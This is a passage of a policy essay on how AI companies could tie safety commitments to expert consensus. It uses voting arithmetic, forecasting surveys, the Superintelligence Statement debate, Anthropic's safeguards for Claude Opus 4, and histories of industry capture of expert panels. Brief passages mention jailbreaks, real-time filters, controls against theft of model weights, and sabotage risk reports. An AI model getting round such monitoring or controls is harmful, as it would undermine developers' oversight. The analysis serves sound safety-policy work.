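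The letter won broad support partly because it is loosely worded. Its signatories ask the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz considers the ambiguity deliberate and wise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could easily wipe out humanity, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction.

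The signatories' comments support his point. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favor of stopping, while another thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. Both signed a request for better tools, but they might well have disagreed if a trigger had depended on their judgment of whether a particular model was too dangerous to release.

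## How agreement is measured and what happens before it is reached

A company that has chosen its experts still has to find out whether they agree. It could hold a vote, run several rounds of anonymous estimates, survey a whole field or wait for a drafted assessment. The same experts could reach a consensus under one method but not another.

### Ways to find out whether experts agree

The simplest way to measure agreement is a vote. Each member of a panel answers yes or no, and the company's policy sets how many yes votes are needed. The result is clear and dated, but a yes from a member who is barely persuaded counts as much as a yes from one who is certain. Standards bodies, which have formal definitions of consensus, often look for the absence of sustained objections instead.

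In a Delphi exercise, experts send anonymous estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates a summary and asks for new estimates, usually over two or three rounds. The experts do not have to meet. Anonymity makes it easier for them to contradict a famous colleague or back down from their own earlier positions.

Estimates tend to converge between survey rounds. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a two-round survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 participants answered again after seeing the results of a relevant laboratory trial and one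 another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the range narrowed considerably.

The trial was a good reason to change an estimate, and a stronger one than other people's answers, but the survey can't separate the two effects. If experts converge by copying one another, their increased agreement doesn't reflect any added knowledge.

A survey can cover far more people. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, describes one meant to be quick enough that busy scientists would answer. Each scientist got a very short email, nearly always from someone at their own institution, with a link to a single statement and a five-point scale. In June 2023 the emails went to 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Within a month 6,807 of them (33.9 percent) had answered, more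 than twice the response rate AI Impacts got from AI researchers.

In a survey by Vickers and colleagues, 93.2 percent of participants agreed that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. That seems low for something so well established. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses help to cause it. Vickers and colleagues suspect that others think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, or simply like to disagree. If a company's safety commitment required 95 percent of AI researchers to agree on a statement, it would probably never be triggered.

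Late respondents were also more sceptical. Agreement was 95.2 percent halfway through the survey, after 4,505 answers, and then fell. It would have met a 95 percent threshold in the second week but dropped below it by the fourth, so a trigger of this kind needs a fixed closing date.

The wording of the question needs just as much care. Coda Story reports that Vickers once tested a question about the colour of grass, expecting everyone to agree. His colleagues argued about whether grass has a colour at all or only reflects light of certain wavelengths, and the data were nearly worthless. A question about whether something is "dangerous" leaves even more room for disagreement over what the word means.

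The method would be difficult to use on frontier AI. Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, partly because their email addresses are rarely public, but most people with access to unreleased models work in industry. To protect anonymity, they also left out any field with fewer than ten scientists at a given institution, and few universities have ten people who study how AI models might help to make a pathogen.

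The last method is a drafted assessment with graded confidence, as used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors review the published research and attach standard terms to their findings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" for 10 percent at most. Governments then approve the summary line by line. Scientists who would split on a yes-or-no vote can often agree on how uncertain they are. But a full cycle takes years, and AI companies now release new models every few weeks or months.

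### Fifteen experts vote

The number of votes required makes an enormous difference. Suppose a panel has fifteen members, each of whom is right 70 percent of the time, whether the model in question is dangerous or safe. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least *m* of *n* members vote "dangerous" is

P(at least *m* votes) = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*

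Each term is the probability that exactly *k* members vote "dangerous". It equals the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*, times the probability that those members vote "dangerous" and the others don't. Here *n* is 15, and *p*, the probability that any one member votes "dangerous", is 0.7 if the model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is safe.

| Votes needed for a finding of danger | Chance of catching a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
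|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 70% |
| 8 (a majority) | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 30% | 0.01% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 0.5% | About 1 in 70 million |

A majority is right 95 percent of the time, although each of its members is right only 70 percent of the time.

Requiring 12 votes, or four-fifths of the panel, nearly eliminates false alarms but misses seven out of ten dangerous models. A company that wanted to catch dangerous models would do better to follow the opinion of one member picked at random. The requirement also helps anyone who wants to prevent a finding, because any four members can block one.

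Nobody would call a vote of 8 to 7 a consensus. The word suggests something like 12 of the 15 votes or more. This is awkward for consensus triggers, because requiring a large majority guards only against false alarms. Drafters who want to sound careful will still be tempted to require one.

### When experts share their mistakes

Real experts do not make their mistakes independently. They read the same papers and trained in the same departments. Goldman's argument about experts who repeat one another covers the extreme case, in which the second opinion adds nothing. A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

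effective number of experts = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *n* experts carries roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent experts, where *r* is the average correlation between the experts' errors. This correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With fifteen experts and an *r* of 0.3, the result is 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3), or about 2.9 independent experts.

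A majority of three independent experts, each right 70 percent of the time, is right 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). So the panel's reliability falls from 95 percent to about 78 percent. This figure is approximate because the formula strictly describes the precision of an average, not the reliability of a vote.

Adding members hardly helps when the correlation *r* is 0.3. Thirty experts are then equivalent to 3.1 independent ones and a thousand to 3.3, since the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Halving the correlation to 0.15 makes the original fifteen equivalent to 4.8. A company would therefore gain more by replacing a few of its AI evaluators with virologists who have never worked with them than by doubling the panel.

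### How likely a danger must be before action pays

All these rules concern whether the experts believe a model is dangerous, but a company deciding whether to act should ask whether the danger is likely enough to justify the drawbacks of acting.

Let *C* be the cost of acting, for example by holding back a model for three months, and *L* the harm if the model is dangerous and the company does nothing. If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, the expected harm from doing nothing is *pL*. Acting is better when *C* < *pL*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the harm is twenty times the cost of acting, the company should act once the probability of danger passes 1/20, or 5 percent, even though every expert on the panel could still honestly say that the model is probably safe.

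The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If it prevents half, the threshold doubles to 10 percent. *C* should also include any danger that acting creates, such as a careless rival taking the lead.

A more serious problem is that *L* is often a guess. Someone who estimates the harm at a billion times the cost can demand action on a one-in-a-billion chance, and almost any new technology would fail that test. The rule is most useful where people can roughly estimate both the harm and the cost.

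The voting rules look quite different in this light. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that *L* is 20*C*. The average costs per model are:

- 2*C* if the company never acts;
- *C* if it always acts;
- 0.24*C* if it acts on a majority vote of the fifteen independent experts;
- 1.44*C* if it waits for 12 votes.

Waiting for 12 votes costs more than acting every time without asking anyone.

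The company might have to act even when most of the panel thinks the model is safe. Each vote for danger multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote for safety divides them by the same amount. If the company started at even odds and the panel voted 9 to 6 for safety, the odds of danger would fall to (3/7)³, or a 7 percent chance, which is still above 5 percent. Graded language can also mislead, because a drafted assessment would call a 7 percent chance of danger "very unlikely", and few executives would read that as an instruction to stop.

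#### A real case

Biological risk is one of the few areas where experts have supplied suitable numerical estimates. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

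A panel that gives these answers would not agree that an epidemic is likely, yet the two safeguards together reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. If such an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, which Parry and colleagues treated as comparable to 100,000 deaths, the safeguards would be worth up to $8.5 billion a year. This estimate assumes AI models that can enable half of all beginners to make influenza, and only part of the benefit is attributable to AI companies. But a safety commitment that took effect only when most experts expected an epidemic would provide none of this benefit.

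### The two defaults

Suppose the 15-member panel needs 12 votes to find a model dangerous and 12 to find it safe. Seven times out of ten it will reach neither finding, and the company will follow the default.

| | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless 12 members find it dangerous | The company releases it 70% of the time | The company almost always releases it |
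| Hold back unless 12 members find it safe | The company almost never releases it | The company holds it back 70% of the time |

The experts and their votes are the same in both rows, but the default determines who is harmed when the experts can't agree. The first row's default exposes the public to most of the dangerous models, while the second row's deprives the company and its customers of most of the safe ones.

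#### Proceeding until experts agree on danger

Most countries allow ordinary software to be released without prior agreement that it is safe, and there is a decent case for this default. People learn a lot about a product from its use, most new products are fairly harmless, and delaying a useful one also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. The default also puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop something, as liberal societies usually do.

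The main objection to waiting for expert consensus is that the evidence needed to reach it may come from the harm itself. That is tolerable if a chatbot gives bad tax advice and the company can correct it, but much less so if the harm is an epidemic or if somebody has already copied a model's weights.

The company also has little reason to help the experts reach agreement. It can decline to fund a study, share little data or ask for another round of tests, and it can keep selling its product in the meantime. Even a conscientious manager with a limited budget will tend to put off an expensive experiment whose only possible effect is to close the business down.

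#### Forbidding until experts agree on safety

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence instead proposes banning development by default. The ban could not end until scientists broadly agreed that development "will be done safely and controllably". The statement defines superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

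The phrase "will be" is hard to satisfy because the consensus has to cover the conduct of developers as well as the technology. Scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it.

When the statement came out on 22 October 2025, its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This list of signatories is evidence of broad public concern, but it can't show where scientific opinion stands. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement's proposal was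 "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Scientists from China and the West had made a similar but more detailed proposal a year earlier through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on governments to set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to doing something unacceptable. A developer would need to do only limited testing of a model below these thresholds, but for a model above them it should submit a quantitative safety case that "would convince the scientific community" that the system is safe.

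The phrase "would convince" is vague because it doesn't require anyone to ask the scientific community. IDAIS also suggests that governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. This trigger is much more usable because it gives the experts a specific document to judge and doesn't affect developers of weaker models. Most proposals for expert approval have no way to withdraw it later, but IDAIS also wants automatic checks that the safety case's assumptions still hold, and a safe shutdown if the model is running outside the conditions it was designed for.

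#### The argument over "until"

Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, made the best-known objections to the superintelligence statement. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate from late 2025, he argued that researchers can only find out whether a superintelligent system is safe by building at least large parts of it and testing them in a constrained setting. A ban that lasts until scientists agree would therefore prevent the research that might bring them to agree. Ball also thinks it could be dangerous for governments to exempt one approved group, because that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

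He also doubted that anyone could define superintelligence in a law without banning things people want. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, was better than any human at law and coding, and was speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily threaten anybody.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the law need not define superintelligence because it could list the harms that society won't accept and leave each company to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that its system would not cause them. Drug companies already have to do this. Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific claims about an aircraft's parts, such as the composition of the turbines, rather than proof that it will never crash.

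Tegmark's argument about definitions is the stronger one. Judging whether a company can keep control of its system is already hard, and a ruling on whether the system counts as superintelligent would not help the experts who have to do it.

His answer is weaker on the point about testing. IDAIS's proposal partly addresses that point, because experts who approve further training one step at a time could learn from each model before allowing the next. This works only if weaker models misbehave in the same ways as stronger ones, which researchers can't establish in advance.

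Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that Ball wrote he would have kept quiet if the statement had been that nobody should ever build superintelligence. His worry was the "until proven safe" condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

Both reactions make sense. A permanent ban is a statement of values, and it clearly isn't about to become law. A conditional ban needs an institution to decide when the condition is met, and Ball was worried about that institution. Mowshowitz, who signed, does not think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That is sensible, but it turns a scientific question into a political one, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special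 authority over how much of it everyone else should accept.

### How fast the evidence settles things

Both defaults would matter less if experts reached agreement quickly. The record on biological risk is not encouraging.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also estimated when AI would reach various abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to troubleshoot failed experiments. They thought this ability would raise the annual risk of a major epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Most expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

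A company that had planned its safeguards around these forecasts would have been more than five years late. A larger panel would not have cancelled out the error, because most of the experts were wrong in the same direction, which is the problem that the formula for shared mistakes describes.

Forecasts in the same field then erred in the opposite direction. In the trial that Parry and colleagues' forecasters later saw, a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to complete all three core tasks. In fact, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the others did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The virologists,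 who know the most about such work, were the least accurate, forecasting 40 percent for the AI group and 30 percent for the others, though there were only 17 of them.

Experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. A trigger based on matching virologists on the test would have taken effect in spring 2025, while one based on helping novices in a laboratory would not have taken effect that summer. Drafters can reasonably choose either. In both cases, measurement corrected the experts' forecasts in a few months, which is a good reason to have experts agree in advance on a test and a pass mark instead of asking them later what they believe.

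Measurements also go out of date. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected only 7 percent of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. Given what happened with the virology test, those forecasts are somewhat suspect.

#### Acting before anyone agrees

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards and said publicly that it had not established whether the model needed them.

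The safeguards consisted mainly of automatic filters that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content, plus more than 100 security controls against theft of the model weights. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and occasionally blocked harmless questions. Anthropic could remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

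This decision fits the expected-cost rule, whether or not anyone at Anthropic did the calculation. The safeguards had small, mostly reversible drawbacks and the possible harm was very large, so a modest probability of that harm was enough to justify them. Stopping all training would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence. Anthropic also made the decision alone, about safeguards it had been preparing for months, and waiting for outside experts to agree would only have delayed it.

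Anthropic would have waited a long time for the experts to agree. In February 2026, nine months later, it wrote that the level of biological risk from its models was still an open question. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

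When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that thresholds would help create a shared view of the risks. When a model crossed one, the company would publish its evidence, and other developers and governments would respond. Anthropic now says that this mostly did not happen, although there was "some of this effect". Because the company was itself uncertain, it had a weak case when it tried to persuade others.

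Anthropic has an interest in this account, since the ambiguity was also one of its reasons for dropping the promise to pause, but the forecasting results support it. A consensus trigger also requires more than Anthropic's thresholds did. If a company with full access to the model could not decide in nine months whether the model had reached a threshold, a panel of outsiders with less access would probably have been no quicker.

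The company partly avoided the problem for automated AI research. Also in February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. People can disagree about whether a model is clearly more capable, but much less than about whether it can do a researcher's job. Because the report depended on the easier question, this less demanding duty applied earlier.

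### What experts think of the rules themselves

The fullest evidence on how experts would design such rules comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the research organisation GovAI and the OECD. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, from government, business, universities and civil society. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

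The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, with an average score of 1.56. They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They rejected the idea that AI companies should set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, that governments should (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08). They favored accredited third parties (1.28) over the companies themselves (0.79) to check whether a system has crossed a threshold.

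That is good support for outside judgement, but it gets weaker as the consequences become more expensive. These are the averages for what should happen when a model crosses a capability threshold:

| Response | Average score |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Tell the company's board | 1.20 |
| Tell an independent public body | 1.16 |
| Prepare a safety case | 0.97 |
| Pause development and deployment, if adequate safeguards are impossible | 0.83 |

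When Schuett and colleagues asked more generally whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses, the average score fell to 0.50, and the answers were among the most divided in the survey. A strict rule that a company may not deploy a system above a certain level of risk scored 0.00, mainly because the experts did not trust current methods of estimating risk. They supported a pause much more strongly (1.27) when a model had crossed a "red line", but the survey defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, so the definition partly implied the answer.

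Respondents from the private sector supported some of the duties less than other respondents did. They rated telling an independent public body at 0.50, while everyone else rated it at 1.33. A company that filled its panel from industry could therefore get a different answer even on a fairly undemanding duty.

The survey was also slow. The experts answered in September and October 2024, after three deadline extensions, and the results came out in August 2025. During those ten months, o3 matched the virologists and Anthropic switched on its safeguards.

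## How expert consensus is captured or manufactured

A rule that sets how many experts must agree also determines how many of them someone would have to control to decide the result. Capture occurs when a party with a stake in the result controls or steadily influences the experts. A company that wants to keep selling a risky model has to prevent them from agreeing, so that the trigger never fires. A company has to get them to agree if it wants the trigger to fire against a competitor or wants a panel to certify its own system.

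### Four seats or twelve

Preventing expert consensus is usually much easier than manufacturing it. On a panel of fifteen that needs twelve votes for a finding, four captured members can block every finding, but forcing one takes twelve. If a simple majority is enough, blocking or forcing a finding takes eight.

A company can do a lot of damage with fewer seats than that. Suppose, as before, that each honest member is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. Captured members always vote as their patron wants, which is "safe" in the columns about catching a danger and "dangerous" in the columns about false alarms.

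| Captured members | Twelve votes needed: chance of catching a real danger | Twelve votes needed: chance of a false alarm | Majority: chance of catching a real danger | Majority: chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.01% | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.07% | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 57% | 43% |
| 8 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 100% |

Two captured members are enough to make the twelve-vote panel nearly useless as a warning system, while eight members who want a false alarm would get one only about one time in eight. Under majority rule, blocking a warning and forcing a false one are equally easy. Requiring a large majority makes a vote look like a consensus, but it also gives the advantage to those who want to block a warning.

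Who gains from blocking a consensus depends on what happens without one. If a model stays off the market until twelve members find it safe, a competitor that controls four seats can keep it off.

Blocking is also easier to hide. A member who wants to prevent a finding only has to ask for more evidence, as good scientists often do, and it is hard to prove that the doubt is insincere. Often the doubt is sincere. A company that helps choose the panel can block a finding without bribing anyone if it can find four people who already disagree with the rest.

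### The tobacco companies and their doubts

The best-documented campaign to keep experts divided, or at least make them look divided, was the tobacco industry's, which began in 1953. *Reader's Digest* had published "Cancer by the Carton" in December 1952, and doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York had then found that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. In an internal review in February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, wrote that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The public saw such documents only decades later, when lawsuits forced the companies to release them.

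In December 1953, the heads of six tobacco companies agreed to use science to fight the scientific evidence against smoking. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and advertised in more than 400 newspapers that they would support research into smoking and health. They put a respected geneticist, C. C. Little, in charge of a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized studies favorable to the industry and questioned the others. This account comes from *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which draws on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

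The committee could help the industry by supporting sound research. For example, it supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Every other cause of lung cancer made it harder to blame cigarettes. "Doubt is our product," an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo describing the general idea.

The tobacco companies had less success against a panel with fixed members and a definite question. In 1962, the US Surgeon General let interested organisations, including the industry's Tobacco Institute, strike names from the list of candidates before he appointed ten experts to review the evidence. About half of the ten smoked. The panel reported in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

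Letting the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates for the Surgeon General's panel on smoking was risky, but it made the panel hard to dismiss, and the right to reject a candidate is much weaker than the right to appoint one. The industry had no votes on the panel, so it could not block the finding, though it disputed the finding in public for decades. A commitment to act on the panel's report would have taken effect when the report came out in January 1964, whereas a commitment to act once "scientists agree" would have left the companies arguing about whether scientists agreed.

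### Misleading people with true results

Tobacco companies also gave politicians money, and many doctors and legislators smoked. It is therefore hard to tell from the history how much the campaign for doubt delayed regulation. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to isolate the effect of the propaganda. It works like this:

1. Scientists compare two treatments. A is known to work half the time. B is actually a little better, and works perhaps 55 percent of the time, but nobody knows that yet.
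2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. Those who favor B test it a fixed number of times in each round, while the others use A and learn nothing new about B.
3. The scientists share results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
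5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly.

The propagandist never invents or alters a result, and the scientists are all honest and competent. Even so, across a wide range of settings, the scientists became more than 99 percent sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose twenty scientists each test B ten times, and a policymaker who listens to ten of them is trying to decide whether B works 55 or 45 percent of the time. Each study multiplies the odds in favor of B by

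(0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, which multiplies the policymaker's odds in favor of the truth by 1.22. Ten such studies multiply them by about 7.4. But 26 percent of studies will have fewer than five successes by chance, which gives the propagandist about 5.2 studies to circulate in each round. A typical one has 3.5 successes and divides the odds by 1.84, and together they divide the odds by about 24. The two sets of studies combined reduce the policymaker's odds by more than two-thirds.

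If each scientist ran 100 tests instead of ten, the policymaker would quickly learn the truth, because misleading studies would be rarer and each honest one would carry much more weight. The propagandist also did worse in the simulations when B was much better than A, or when policymakers listened to more of the scientists. Adding scientists often made matters worse if policymakers still listened to the same number, because a bigger field produces more results that are misleading by chance, which the propagandist can circulate.

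Some of the effect comes from counting the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting and got weaker but similar results.

In the model, the propagandist could also run its own studies and publish only the convenient ones. This worked best when the studies were as small as possible. If the propagandist could pay for 1,000 tests of B, one large study would almost certainly favor B, but 1,000 studies of one test each would produce about 450 in which B failed, and it could publish only those. Sharing other people's studies often worked better still, and was cheaper and harder to detect.

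Even a journalist with no stake in the outcome can have some of the same effect as a propagandist. In another version of the model, the journalist reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than if they had seen two results chosen at random, and often much more slowly. This is probably a reason for drafters to be wary of giving a panel's majority and minority equal space.

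The model is simple, and it assumes that policymakers never suspect anyone of filtering the evidence. It can't prove what happened with tobacco. But AI safety has the features that made the model's policymakers easy to mislead, including small studies, ambiguous results and a fast-growing literature that few people have time to read. A company could keep a panel divided over whether its AI models help novices make pathogens without running any experiments, by sending the panel every genuine study that found no effect.

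### Biased researchers and selected ones

The scientists in that model were immune to the propaganda, but in practice companies also try to influence researchers. Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, describe the history of DES, a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s, most likely because the manufacturers kept recommending the drug whatever the trials found. It later turned out to cause cancer and infertility in some of the women's children.

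Holman and Bruner modelled a network of honest doctors and one company that reports inflated results for its inferior drug. Even if every doctor starts out with the right belief, the agreement can't last. Once all the doctors prescribe the better drug, only the company is still testing the worse one, so all the reported results for it are good. Eventually a doctor tries it, gets disappointing results and warns the others, who drop it, and the cycle starts again.

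In one set of simulations, six doctors with few connections prescribed the better drug 42 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when every doctor could see all the others' results. They did better still when they gradually gave less weight to any source whose results clashed with their beliefs. With a strongly biased company, doctors who had to listen to everyone almost never prescribed the better drug, while those who could discount sources this way prescribed it 80 percent of the time.

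A large bias is fairly easy to detect, so small ones are the main danger. Some doctors also kept trusting the company because its data had shaped their beliefs from the beginning, so its new data looked normal to them. An AI safety panel that learned most of what it knows about a model from the developer could have the same problem.

#### Honest scientists, chosen by the funder

A funder can bias a field without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their main example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

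In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Suppressing them seemed likely to prevent heart attacks, so both approaches were respectable. Drug companies funded the faster one. They asked Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

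The funded researchers published more, wrote the textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard one. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth advocated much the same methods before and after he started working with the industry.

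In the formal version, twenty researchers choose between a drug that works 45 percent of the time and no treatment, which works 50 percent of the time. Their methods differ slightly, and some make the drug look better than it is. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method does this by more than a set margin. From time to time, a newcomer replaces one of the researchers and learns the methods of an existing researcher. Newcomers are more likely to learn from productive researchers.

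All these researchers were honest, and none changed methods for money. Yet even modest funding made the field much less likely to settle on the right answer, because researchers whose methods favored the company produced more of the data and trained more of the newcomers. When everyone started with the same method, the company had no methods to choose between, and its money did not have this effect.

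Independent public funding made the problem worse when the funder rewarded productivity, because the most productive researchers were often those the company had already paid, and they then received a second grant. Public funding helped only when the funder ignored work that the company had financed.

AI evaluators have a similar choice between respectable methods, since the written virology test made models look dangerous and the laboratory trial with novices did not. A developer could fund whichever method supported the conclusion it wanted, reassuring or alarming, and in ten years the field could be full of experts who sincerely agreed with it.

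### Channels of influence in AI

Research money is the most familiar of these channels. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, and OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced another $10 million in grants. Though tiny for the industry, these sums matter to an academic field with few other funders. The work deserved funding, but the heart drugs case shows that this doesn't remove the risk, because selection works even when the researchers are good.

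Access to models may matter more than grants, because an evaluator can raise money elsewhere but can get access to an unreleased model only from its developer. The developer can select evaluators whose methods suit it without asking anyone to soften a conclusion. Those it selects then publish the most interesting reports and train the next generation of evaluators.

Confidentiality terms limit what the experts can tell one another. A panel could be captured even if all its members were honest, because each might know something important that they had promised not to disclose. Terms for employees also matter because former employees are among the best-informed candidates for any panel. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox reported this, the company apologised and dropped the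 terms.

Experts move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Mikita Balesni helped found the evaluation firm Apollo Research and later joined OpenAI, as did Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the company, although people who move may also remain independent. Balesni and Wang became two of the stronger advocates of outside evaluation at OpenAI, until the company dismissed them.

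Companies also control what their own researchers publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Anonymous sources close to OpenAI told WIRED, as reported by Windows Central, that the company has become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms and keener on positive findings. Anonymous sources are weak evidence, but if their account is right, OpenAI has used the strategy that Weatherall and colleagues modelled, in which the published studies are all genuine but misleading as a whole.

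#### FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark shows how money, access and confidentiality can combine. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2 percent of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent.

Most people learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Under its contract, Epoch could not disclose the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back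 some problems as a check.

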